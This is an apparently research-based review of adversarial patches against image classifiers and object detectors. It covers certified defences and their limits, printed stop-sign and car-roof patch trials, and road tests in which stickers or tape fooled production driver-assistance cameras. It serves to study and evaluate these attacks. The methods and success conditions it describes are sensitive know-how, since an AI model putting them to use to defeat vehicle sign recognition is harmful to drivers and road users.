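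Attackers who know the defence do better. LGS, which smooths areas of sharp contrast, fails if the attacker makes the patch smooth, and SAC is also easy to bypass. PAD held up well, and DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, was less affected than NutNet. According to the benchmark, PAD's large segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness make attacks hard to optimise. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also relied on hidden or random gradients, so a better attack may defeat PAD and DIFFender too.

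Some patches evade defences they were not tailored to. *IAP* (2025) optimised hard-to-see patches against the classifier alone. These patches evaded all six detect-and-erase defences tested with high success rates, whereas Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker succeeded at most 46.8% of the time.

Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, are also hard to detect. NutNet raised average precision by 31 to 38 points against three conventional kinds of patch but by only 7 to 10 points against two natural-looking ones. But the natural-looking patches did less damage to begin with, leaving average precision above 70% with no defence.

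Another approach is adversarial training on patched pictures. In the road-sign simulations by Hingun and colleagues, it stopped most attacks with the smallest patch, but two large patches still succeeded more than half the time on two of the three detectors. *IPG* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the many places a patch can appear. Training can cover only a sample of positions and patterns, and an attacker can search for one it missed.

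### Outside the guarantee

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the proof doesn't cover larger patches. Assuming a larger maximum lowers certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% with 32-pixel patches to 46.1% with 64-pixel patches and 20.5% with 112-pixel patches, which fill a quarter of the image.

The road-sign guarantee covers patches that fill up to 2.4% of the picture. The smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues simulated was 10 inches square, which would fill 7.7% of a picture cropped tightly around a 36-inch stop sign. An attacker could easily print a patch larger than the guarantee covers.

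Certifying a defence against several patches is harder still. Covering two patches takes a pair of masks instead of a single mask, so the check has to include all combinations of up to four masks. With a grid of 36 masks, this takes 66,711 predictions per picture, about 100 times as many as for one patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% patch. PatchCURE cannot certify any picture against two patches of 48 pixels or more. *SpaNN* (2025) offers no proof, but reports at least 86% accuracy in detecting attacks on object detectors, regardless of the number of patches.

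Masking cannot help against a pattern that covers the whole object, such as camouflage over an entire car, because any mask that hides the pattern hides the car too. The proof allows any content within an area of the assumed size, so it applies to light projected there, but not to light that spills over the whole sign.

The proofs also cover only one model's answer to one picture. A car combines many frames and may store signs it has already detected, which can help or hinder an attack. For multimodal models, guarantees exist mainly for parts such as the image encoder. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole path from picture to written answer remains difficult.

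## Printed patches in controlled physical trials

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples could still fool classifiers in the physical world. In the first trial, reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs from ImageNet, printed them on ordinary paper with an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the results to Inception v3, a classifier whose parameters they knew. Codes in the corners of each page let a program crop and straighten the pictures. The researchers took the photographs in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

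They measured the damage with a destruction rate:

d = (altered pictures that fooled the model as files but not as photographs) / (altered pictures that fooled the model as files).

This counts only pictures that the model got right before the alteration. The table gives results for three methods at 16/255, each tested on 102 random photographs.

| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed altered prints | Accuracy on photographed unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
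|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as in the panda attack | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label attack was the strongest on digital images but the weakest after printing. Kurakin and colleagues think that its repeated steps find finer combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing easily disturb. Choosing images that the model misclassified with high confidence did not solve the problem. In a second test, they kept only images whose digital versions the model had got wrong with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate for the least-likely-label attack rose to 87.5%, while the rate for the one-step attack fell to 5.1%.

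They also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them. This demonstrated a black-box physical attack, but they reported no success rate.

### The objection about distance

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed flat pages from close up, but a car's camera captures a sign from many distances. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether this difference matters. They used their knowledge of the YOLO detector and a traffic-sign classifier to alter pictures of stop signs so that they would fool these models, then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. To give the attacks a good chance of working, two of their three methods allowed very large perturbations of up to 51/255.

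| Target and method | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, one step | 78% | 82% |
| Detector, many steps | 32% | 86% |
| Detector, search for a small change | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier, one step | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier, many steps | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier, search for a small change | 90% | 100% |

They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made mistakes on the altered prints that it didn't also make on unaltered ones. It labelled one altered sign a "sports ball" in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. The team argued that a car taking a majority vote over the frames would usually be right.

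The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the rates at that distance are based on few signs. One attack on the classifier worked much better from farther away, probably because its pattern was coarser. That fits the team's narrower claim that a perturbation works best at one distance and weakens at others. None of the methods was designed to find a pattern that works at several distances, and the team left open whether anyone could find one.

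### A turtle and a stop sign

Athalye and colleagues responded with expectation over transformation, the method of averaging over simulated views. They applied it to the surface colours of 3D-printed objects and included random colour errors because colours varied between prints. They knew the target model, Inception v3, and photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The model classified unaltered prints of a turtle and a baseball correctly every time. It classified the altered turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and correctly in 2%. It classified the altered baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%.

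In simulation, the classifier gave 200 altered objects the chosen label 83.4% of the time on average. The turtle came close to that figure and the baseball fell well short, but two objects are too few to measure the difference between simulated and physical results.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) returned to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They doubted that simulated changes alone would capture every physical effect, so they also optimised over real photographs of a sign taken at different distances and angles. They designed black and white stickers to pass for graffiti and make a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". The team had built the classifier and knew its parameters.

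The stickers produced the chosen label from all 15 positions in the stationary test, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. The team then mounted a phone in a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. Stickers designed for a second classifier succeeded against it from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car. Another design, which spelled out graffiti words, succeeded against the first classifier from only 10 of the 15 positions.

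Both trials showed that a pattern can keep working as the viewpoint changes if its designer plans for those changes. However, the stickers are obvious to anyone who looks at the sign, so these results do not show that the faint perturbations Lu and colleagues tested would also work.

### Whether a detector would be fooled

The sticker trial did not test whether a system could find the sign, because a person had cropped it out of each frame before the classifier saw it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues at Illinois ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group argued that cropping tightly and resizing to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes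 never fit the sign that tightly, so the pattern appears in a different place each time.

Cropping made the stickers somewhat less effective. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the signs semi-randomly, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, down from 100% and 80%. But the test with detectors also changed the target model, from the two small classifiers the stickers were optimised for to YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The stickers' failure there could be due to how detectors work, to poor transfer, or to both.

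Two months later, three members of the Illinois group built signs that did fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised three patterns on video frames of stop signs, using full knowledge of Faster R-CNN. They tested each pattern twice, first by editing it into video frames and then by sticking a print to a real sign and driving past.

| Pattern | Altered sign detected, edited frames | Altered sign detected, printed | Nearby real sign detected |
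|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, much stronger | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The first two patterns hid the sign almost perfectly in digitally edited frames, but on the road the detector found them about as often as the real sign. Only the third clearly reduced detection on the road. The comparison is not quite even, because the real sign was smaller and the edited frames included those used to design the patterns. Still, this is one of the clearest early measurements of the gap between digital and physical results, and the researchers who made it had doubted that such signs were possible.

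In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) redesigned the attack for YOLO v2, which examines 1,805 candidate boxes in every picture. They lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any box and simulated more changes of size, position and perspective. A poster covering the whole sign hid it from the detector in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, at distances of up to about 9 metres. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors.

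By 2018, the objection still held for faint perturbations and for patterns optimised without much variation in viewpoint, but no longer for large, visible patterns aimed at a known detector. The early trials did not establish how much of a digital score a designer should expect to lose.

### Patches on cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026) tried to measure that loss directly in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They compared two ways to hide a car from an overhead camera, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof and a set of three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. They knew the detector, YOLOv3, and optimised both to lower its objectness score.

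The outdoor figures below are for two parked cars in sunlight, seen from a height of about 40 metres. They are calculated from the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it.

| Placement | Score reduction, edited images | Score reduction outdoors, first car | Score reduction outdoors, second car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 75% | 72% |
| Around the car | 86% | 57% | 25% |

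The roof patch lost no effectiveness, while the strips went from best to worst. Woo and Lee explain that the strips work by disturbing the detector's view of the surroundings, such as road texture and shadows, and that this depends on their exact position relative to the car. An image editor can place the strips perfectly every time, but on a street, small placement errors and changes in viewpoint alter the arrangement. The roof patch is attached to the car, so it stays in position when the car moves.

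The explanation is plausible, but whether the strips beat the roof patch in the digital tests depends on the measure. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, which reflects the detector's final output. It fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with the roof patch and 7.5% with the strips, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly better in the digital tests. A random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision to 20.0%, which suggests that much of the effect comes from covering the roof with any pattern.

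It is also unclear whether Woo and Lee made these outdoor measurements themselves. They describe the filming as part of their own work, but the heading of their outdoor results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), an earlier trial that also put printed patches on car roofs and around cars. If the figures come from that trial, the printed patches may not be the ones that Woo and Lee tested on the computer. The comparison would then still be informative about the two placements, but it would not measure how a particular patch's performance changed between the computer and outdoor tests.

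### Screens, cut-outs and a small robotic car

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, found that their patch's advantage in digital tests mostly held up in physical tests. They designed the patch to hide people even when it looks small. Neighbouring colours blend and fine detail disappears as a camera moves away, so they built the patch from superpixels, which are irregular areas of a single colour. At each step of the search, an algorithm groups pixels that are close in position and colour and gives each group its average colour. Each pixel's gradient is then the average over its group, so the search cannot rely on detail finer than a group.

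On edited images, two superpixel patches reduced the average precision of YOLOv2, the model known to the attackers, to 22% and 16%, while the older patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 25%. For the physical test, the researchers displayed each patch on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so they could swap patches without moving anything. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's scores more than the older patch did at most distances from 2 to 9 metres and at most angles.

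This design is good for ranking patches because pose, position and light stay the same. It is less informative about printed patches, because it used none and took place under controlled laboratory lighting. The score also jumped erratically from one distance to the next. In a further test with real people, the patches often failed when the wearer turned or moved.

A trial on a small robotic car gave much less favourable results. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) attached printed patches resembling animals to a stop sign in front of the car, which ran the detector on its onboard computer. They optimised the patches on a larger version of the detector trained on the same pictures, so the attacker lacked the target's parameters but had a very similar model.

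In each test, the car stood still for 15 seconds while the team recorded the detector's average confidence in "stop". They also tested plain white and black squares as a control. The table gives the results for the largest size.

| Distance | Confidence, unaltered sign | Change, white square | Change, black square | Change, three adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
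| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At the closest distance, a plain white square had about three quarters of the effect of the best patch. At 0.60 metres, the black square had a larger effect than all three patches. Without these controls, the drop at close range would have looked like a successful attack, but most of it came from covering part of the sign. The team did not report a digital score for the same patches, so it is unclear how much of their effect was lost in printing. The trial also measured the detector's confidence rather than whether it missed the sign, and a score of 0.42 may still be enough for it to report a stop sign.

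### Why the conclusions differ

The most optimistic claim is about AdvAD, a patch meant to hide objects from several detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised the patch on two detectors they knew, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD, that they had not used in the optimisation. On edited images, SSD's mean average precision was 32% with the patch and 57% with a plain grey square. They then printed the patch, photographed it indoors and outdoors, and concluded that it kept high success rates despite the change of setting.

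The team reports no success rate for the physical tests, only example pictures. These show that the patch sometimes works in front of a camera, but not that it stayed almost as effective as before, because the reader doesn't know how many photographs the team took or how many failed.

Much of the disagreement among the other trials comes from what each one held fixed. Bagley and colleagues avoided printing, controlled the light, and compared patches with one another. D'Urso and colleagues printed the patch, used a model that the attacker did not fully know, and compared the patch with a plain square. This is a harder test that few earlier trials had included. In the aerial study, the same physical conditions left the attack intact in one placement and ruined it in the other, so no single correction factor converts a digital score into a physical one.

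The strength of the pattern also matters. PhysPatch, which changes pixel values by at most 16/255, succeeded about half as often once it was printed and photographed. A roof patch with no such limit can lose much more contrast before it stops working.

### What the printer and the camera remove

Printing alone can erase a faint perturbation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin and colleagues' set-up with perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary one-step and multi-step perturbations did not survive, and the classifier labelled the photographed prints correctly. The authors call printing distortion the major obstacle. Many one-step perturbations had survived in the earlier trial, so the outcome may depend on the printer, the camera or the classifier.

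In the 2024 trial, an attacker who knew the model could also get round the problem. Nobody can compute an exact gradient through a printer, so the attack calculates the loss from the model's output on the physical version of the picture, then passes the gradient back to the digital file as if printing had changed nothing. In many cases, this approximation reduced the classifier's accuracy on the prints to zero. The same pictures worked poorly as digital files because the attack had optimised them for how they would look once printed. Digital tests can therefore also underestimate how well an attack works in print.

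Kurakin and colleagues applied effects that cameras introduce, one at a time, to 1,000 altered photographs. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the perturbations made in many steps. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% for two of the three attack methods and fewer than 20% for the other. Blur probably does more damage because it mixes neighbouring pixels, which wipes out fine patterns, while a change in brightness shifts all the pixels together and leaves the pattern intact.

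This is why designers penalise fine detail. Woo and Lee varied the weight of that penalty for the strips around the car. On edited images, the strips reduced the detector's score by 33% with no penalty, about 80% with a moderate one and 47% with a very large one, which left the patch almost a single colour. They also cite work from 2024 in which the choice of camera strongly affected how stable an attack was. A patch tested with a phone may therefore perform differently when a car's camera records it.

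### Distance and angle

The number of pixels a patch fills falls with the square of the distance. In the robot trial, the largest patch filled about 14% of the picture at 0.30 metres. At 0.90 metres it would have filled about 1.6%, which helps explain why it had stopped working.

Distance does not always protect a detector, however. In the tests by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, the detector tended to miss altered signs at long range and detect them up close, the opposite of the pattern on the robot. Detectors have difficulty with small signs even without a patch, so a modest disturbance can be enough at long range. Up close, the sign is large and clear, so the patch alone must cause the detector to miss it. On the robot, even the unaltered sign remained easy to detect at the longest distance tested.

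To be dangerous, a patch has to work over the whole stretch of road in which the car must respond to the sign. If the patch hides the sign only at long range, the car detects it on approach, perhaps with enough time to brake, and if the patch works only at very short range, the sign has already been visible for some time. In these trials, the sticker and poster designs of Eykholt and colleagues came closest to working over the whole stretch.

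A flat patch looks narrower from the side, half as wide at 60 degrees, and the angle changes which details blend together. In the sticker trial, the attack on the second classifier succeeded from all seven positions directly in front of the sign but failed from three of the eight angled ones. Two of those failures were at only 15 degrees, so a small angle can matter as much as a large one. Bagley and colleagues expected their patches to weaken steadily towards the sides, but this was only roughly true, and some patches still worked at 45 degrees.

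### Light, background and placement

Lighting can change how well the detector works even without an attack. Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed their strongest pattern in darker and brighter versions and filmed each against trees and against the sky.

| Background and print | Altered sign detected | Real sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, darker print | 12 of 42 (29%) | 42 of 42 (100%) |
| Trees, brighter print | 1 of 35 (3%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
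| Sky, darker print | 43 of 67 (64%) | 60 of 67 (90%) |
| Sky, brighter print | 22 of 65 (34%) | 20 of 61 (33%) |

The brighter print hid the sign almost completely against trees. Against the sky, the detector missed the same print two thirds of the time, but it missed the real sign just as often. An attack success rate calculated without the real sign as a baseline would have included those misses as successful attacks.

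Sunlight also seems to have weakened the roof patches in some of the aerial footage. From a drone at about 60 metres, the average score with the patch ranged from 21% of normal in shade to 75% in sun, although the cars differed as well. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating bad weather while designing a patch does not help, because adding rain, fog, snow and brightness changes reduced the roof patch's effect on the objectness score from 73% to 54%. By their other measure it helped slightly, with the detector's mean average precision falling from 6.0% to 4.1%. Both results come from edited images, so the value of weather training for a printed patch remains unknown.

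Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put their stickers by first letting the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive, so they put the stickers there. The method relies on accurate placement, and they suspect that poorly matched positions explain why the graffiti words did worse. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried restricting their patterns to part of the sign, but these only occasionally fooled the detector, even on edited frames.

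### Unknown models in front of a camera

Nearly all these results come from attackers who knew the target model. The few physical tests on other models suggest that transfer and physical conditions each reduce an attack's success, and that the losses add up. The best example is the poster of Eykholt and colleagues. Indoors, it hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design, in 85.9% of frames, as often as from YOLO v2. That test alone would have suggested that transfer did not weaken the attack. Outdoors, the poster worked in 72.5% of frames on YOLO v2 but only 40.2% on Faster R-CNN.

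Bagley and colleagues had a similar experience. On edited images, their patches transferred well to two small YOLOv5 detectors, but poorly to larger versions and to Faster R-CNN. They also ran the physical test on unfamiliar models, and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Papers rarely admit this. Other teams may have silently left out similar failures, which would make physical black-box attacks look more reliable in published trials than they are.

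## Road tests on production cars

Carmakers keep the models in their driver-assistance systems secret, so an outsider sees only what the dashboard shows and how the car behaves. Since 2019, researchers have attacked a handful of production cars, and their success has ranged from near-certain to none.

### Early demonstrations

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S whose driver-assistance computer the researchers had broken into. A neural network controls the car's automatic wipers by giving each camera image a rain score between 0 and 1. The researchers could submit altered images and read the score. Each query took at least a second, too slow for ZOO and similar methods, so they used a search that moves 50 noise patterns at once towards the best ones found so far. It raised one image's score from 0.01 to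 0.82. For the physical attack, they put a screen in front of the car and used the car's responses to find a pattern that started the wipers.

The researchers also attacked the car's lane recognition, and found it easier to add a lane line than to remove one. Hiding a line took patches that they thought a driver would notice. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection were enough to create a false line, which led the car towards the oncoming lane. They reported no success rate for either attack.

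Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that no driver would encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had praised the work.

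Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the speed-sign reader of an unnamed production car without access to its internals. They altered pictures of speed signs to fool classifiers they had trained themselves, limiting the changes to shades of grey so that they would look like wear. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views, and the team chose the final set from these by hand.

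On a test track in the Negev desert, the researchers drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car reported the attacker's chosen speed or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although that is the goal of a hiding attack. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so it gives little indication of how often an altered sign would work without it.

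The security company McAfee needed much less preparation. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its researchers report that they designed four stickers against their own webcam classifier and put them on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera system in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers until only a two-inch strip of black tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read 85.

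Anyone could apply the tape without a surrogate model, which weakens the case that the stickers worked because of their adversarial design. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee explains that the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The acceleration also seemed to occur only with the first version of the cruise control, when the driver double-tapped a lever.

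Mobileye replied that the altered sign would fool a human too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not make the mistake in a very limited test. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, called such attacks "quite improbable" until cars became truly autonomous.

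### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

These demonstrations showed that some production cars could be fooled, but each covered only one or two models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on four models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and labelled them C1 to C4. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five functions to attack.

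The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones or better. The team then designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations across the five functions.

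The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or while it passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

| Function | Does the car remember signs? | Attacks that worked, out of six |
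|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 |
| C2, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |
| C3, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |
| C4, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 2/30, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to research models in the original papers. Those papers mostly counted individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

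An attack's published transfer rate did not predict its success on the cars. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on all five functions, although its own paper reported success on an unnamed commercial car. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The only other attack that succeeded was SIB, designed on YOLOv5.

An attacker's chances against any particular car also differ from the 6.67% average. Someone who could rent a C2 would find out in an afternoon which two patches work and use one of them. The same person would have found no patch that worked against the other functions.

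### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. To test for this memory, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars seem to store the sign with its location and delete it only after passing that point.

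If a car keeps a sign on the dashboard after a single detection, a hiding attack fails as soon as the camera detects the sign once. This is even harder for the attacker than the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues considered, because the attack has to succeed in every frame instead of half of them. The same design makes an appearing attack easier, because one false detection is enough to display a sign and keep it there.

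But memory does not explain which functions resisted the attacks. C1 had no memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. C2's stop-sign function had memory and was the only function that any attack fooled. The attacks on C1 most likely failed because the patches did not transfer to its model, and poor transfer could also account for much of the failure on C3 and C4. The researchers could not inspect the systems to check this, and they do not explain why C2 was so vulnerable.

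### From one moment to a whole approach

To estimate how much memory matters, Wang and colleagues worked out how success at single moments combines over a whole approach. Suppose that a car can detect the sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to detect and store it. The approach then contains

m = d / (vt)

moments at which the car could store the sign. Let hⱼ be the chance that a hiding attack works at moment j. It has to work at all of them, so if the moments are independent,

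success of the hiding attack = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ.

An appearing attack with a chance aⱼ at each moment fails only if it fails every time:

success of the appearing attack = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

Researchers usually measure success over fixed stretches of road, such as 5 metres, which may be longer or shorter than one moment. If there are n equal stretches with measured success rates fᵢ, each contains m/n = d/(nvt) moments. Giving every moment in a stretch the same rate leads to the formulas in the paper:

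SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) and SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)),

where HA stands for hiding attack, AA for appearing attack and ∏ for the product over all stretches.

If an approach consists of ten independent moments, a hiding attack must work at all ten to succeed, while an appearing attack must work at only one. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment therefore succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and an appearing attack that works 10% of the time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A test that averaged over frames would rate the hiding attack nine times as effective. To succeed in 90% of approaches, the hiding attack would need to work 99% of the time at each moment, and the appearing attack only 21%.

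Wang and colleagues applied the formula to printed versions of the three hiding attacks, filmed outdoors. In this test, the attacker knew the target model.

| Attack | Average share of frames in which it hid the sign | Its worst 5-metre stretch | Calculated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The calculated figures are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. At the longer storage times, one moment spans several stretches, so FTE's result can exceed that of its worst stretch. For transfer to six other research models, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches. The lower figure is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars, which supports the idea that memory matters, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

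The formula also changes which attacks look worth improving. One design for appearing attacks raised the share of successful frames by 22 percentage points, but raised the success rate calculated over the approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

### When the moments are not independent

The formula treats each moment as an independent trial, which is a poor assumption when the view barely changes between moments. At 30 mph and a storage time of 0.05 seconds, the car moves only 67 centimetres between moments, so the formula counts about 45 separate trials over 30 metres. Assuming independence probably makes hiding attacks look weaker than they are and appearing attacks look stronger.

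The next table shows how much this could matter in the ten-moment example. In every row, the hiding attack works at 90% of the moments on average, and the appearing attack at 10%.

| How the moments are related | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| All ten independent | 35% | 65% |
| Two independent groups of five, same result within each group | 81% | 19% |
| Same result at all ten | 90% | 10% |
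| Result depends only on distance: one moment always differs from the other nine | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the hiding attack always fails at one distance, so the car always detects the sign there. The appearing attack always works at one distance, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Real patches probably behave like a mixture of the last two rows. RP2 hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. If the car can store a sign within that range, the attack will usually fail, even if it works well farther away.

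The percentages are therefore rough, but the ranking is sound. Wang and colleagues prove that if the two attacks have equal success rates on each stretch, the appearing attack does at least as well over the whole approach. Their proof assumes that the stretches are independent, but the result holds without that assumption, because a hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its lowest rate on any stretch, while an appearing attack's overall rate is at least its highest.

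The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests were unusually hard for the attacker. With a storage time of one second, a car covering 30 metres has about 13 chances to store the sign at 5 mph but about two at 30 mph. If a patch hid the sign with probability 0.9 at each chance, independently of the others, it would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because the view changes less between chances in a slow car. Still, 28 failures at walking pace do not show that the same patches would fail at ordinary traffic speeds.

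### What four cars can show about the rest

With only three runs per combination, a patch that works on half of all approaches would still fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argue that each run gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that the sunlight would have changed during a longer series of runs. Both points are reasonable, but repeated runs with one print in the same sunlight don't show how the result varies with other prints or weather.

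The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to other cars. The paper estimates that they apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure combines the sales of Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but the team tested only four of these brands and does not say which four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share drops to about 19%, and if it is Mazda, to about 30%. Even these figures assume that one model represents everything its brand sold that year, so "at least" is hard to justify.

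Sales may also be the wrong measure, because the camera and its software often come from a supplier. McAfee estimated that over 40 million vehicles, across many brands, had Mobileye cameras, and the old and new versions responded differently to the same tape. A result for one car could apply to other brands that share its system, or stop applying to that car after an update. Readers cannot tell which, because the team's agreement with the manufacturers included anonymity. The team told all the manufacturers about the results, but the paper does not report their replies or whether C2's maker fixed the problem.

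The tests on four cars show that attacks from research papers can work on a current production car, but that success on research models does not mean they will work on most cars. Four cars are far too few to estimate the share of vulnerable cars. Even if the five functions tested were a random sample, finding one vulnerable function would be compatible with a true share of vulnerable functions anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

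The test also excluded any protection from map data, because no map could contain signs that the team had just put up on a roof. On a public road, a map might alert a car to a real stop sign that its camera missed. Mobileye made this point about autonomous cars in its reply to McAfee. For the brands tested, though, Wang and colleagues found manuals and websites that mention only the camera.

### False signs and later tests

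In a UC Irvine statement about the study (2025), Ningfei Wang said that sign memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The study tested only hiding attacks on its cars, so this claim rests on the formulas and on tests with research models. For those models, SIB's calculated success rate after transfer was 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

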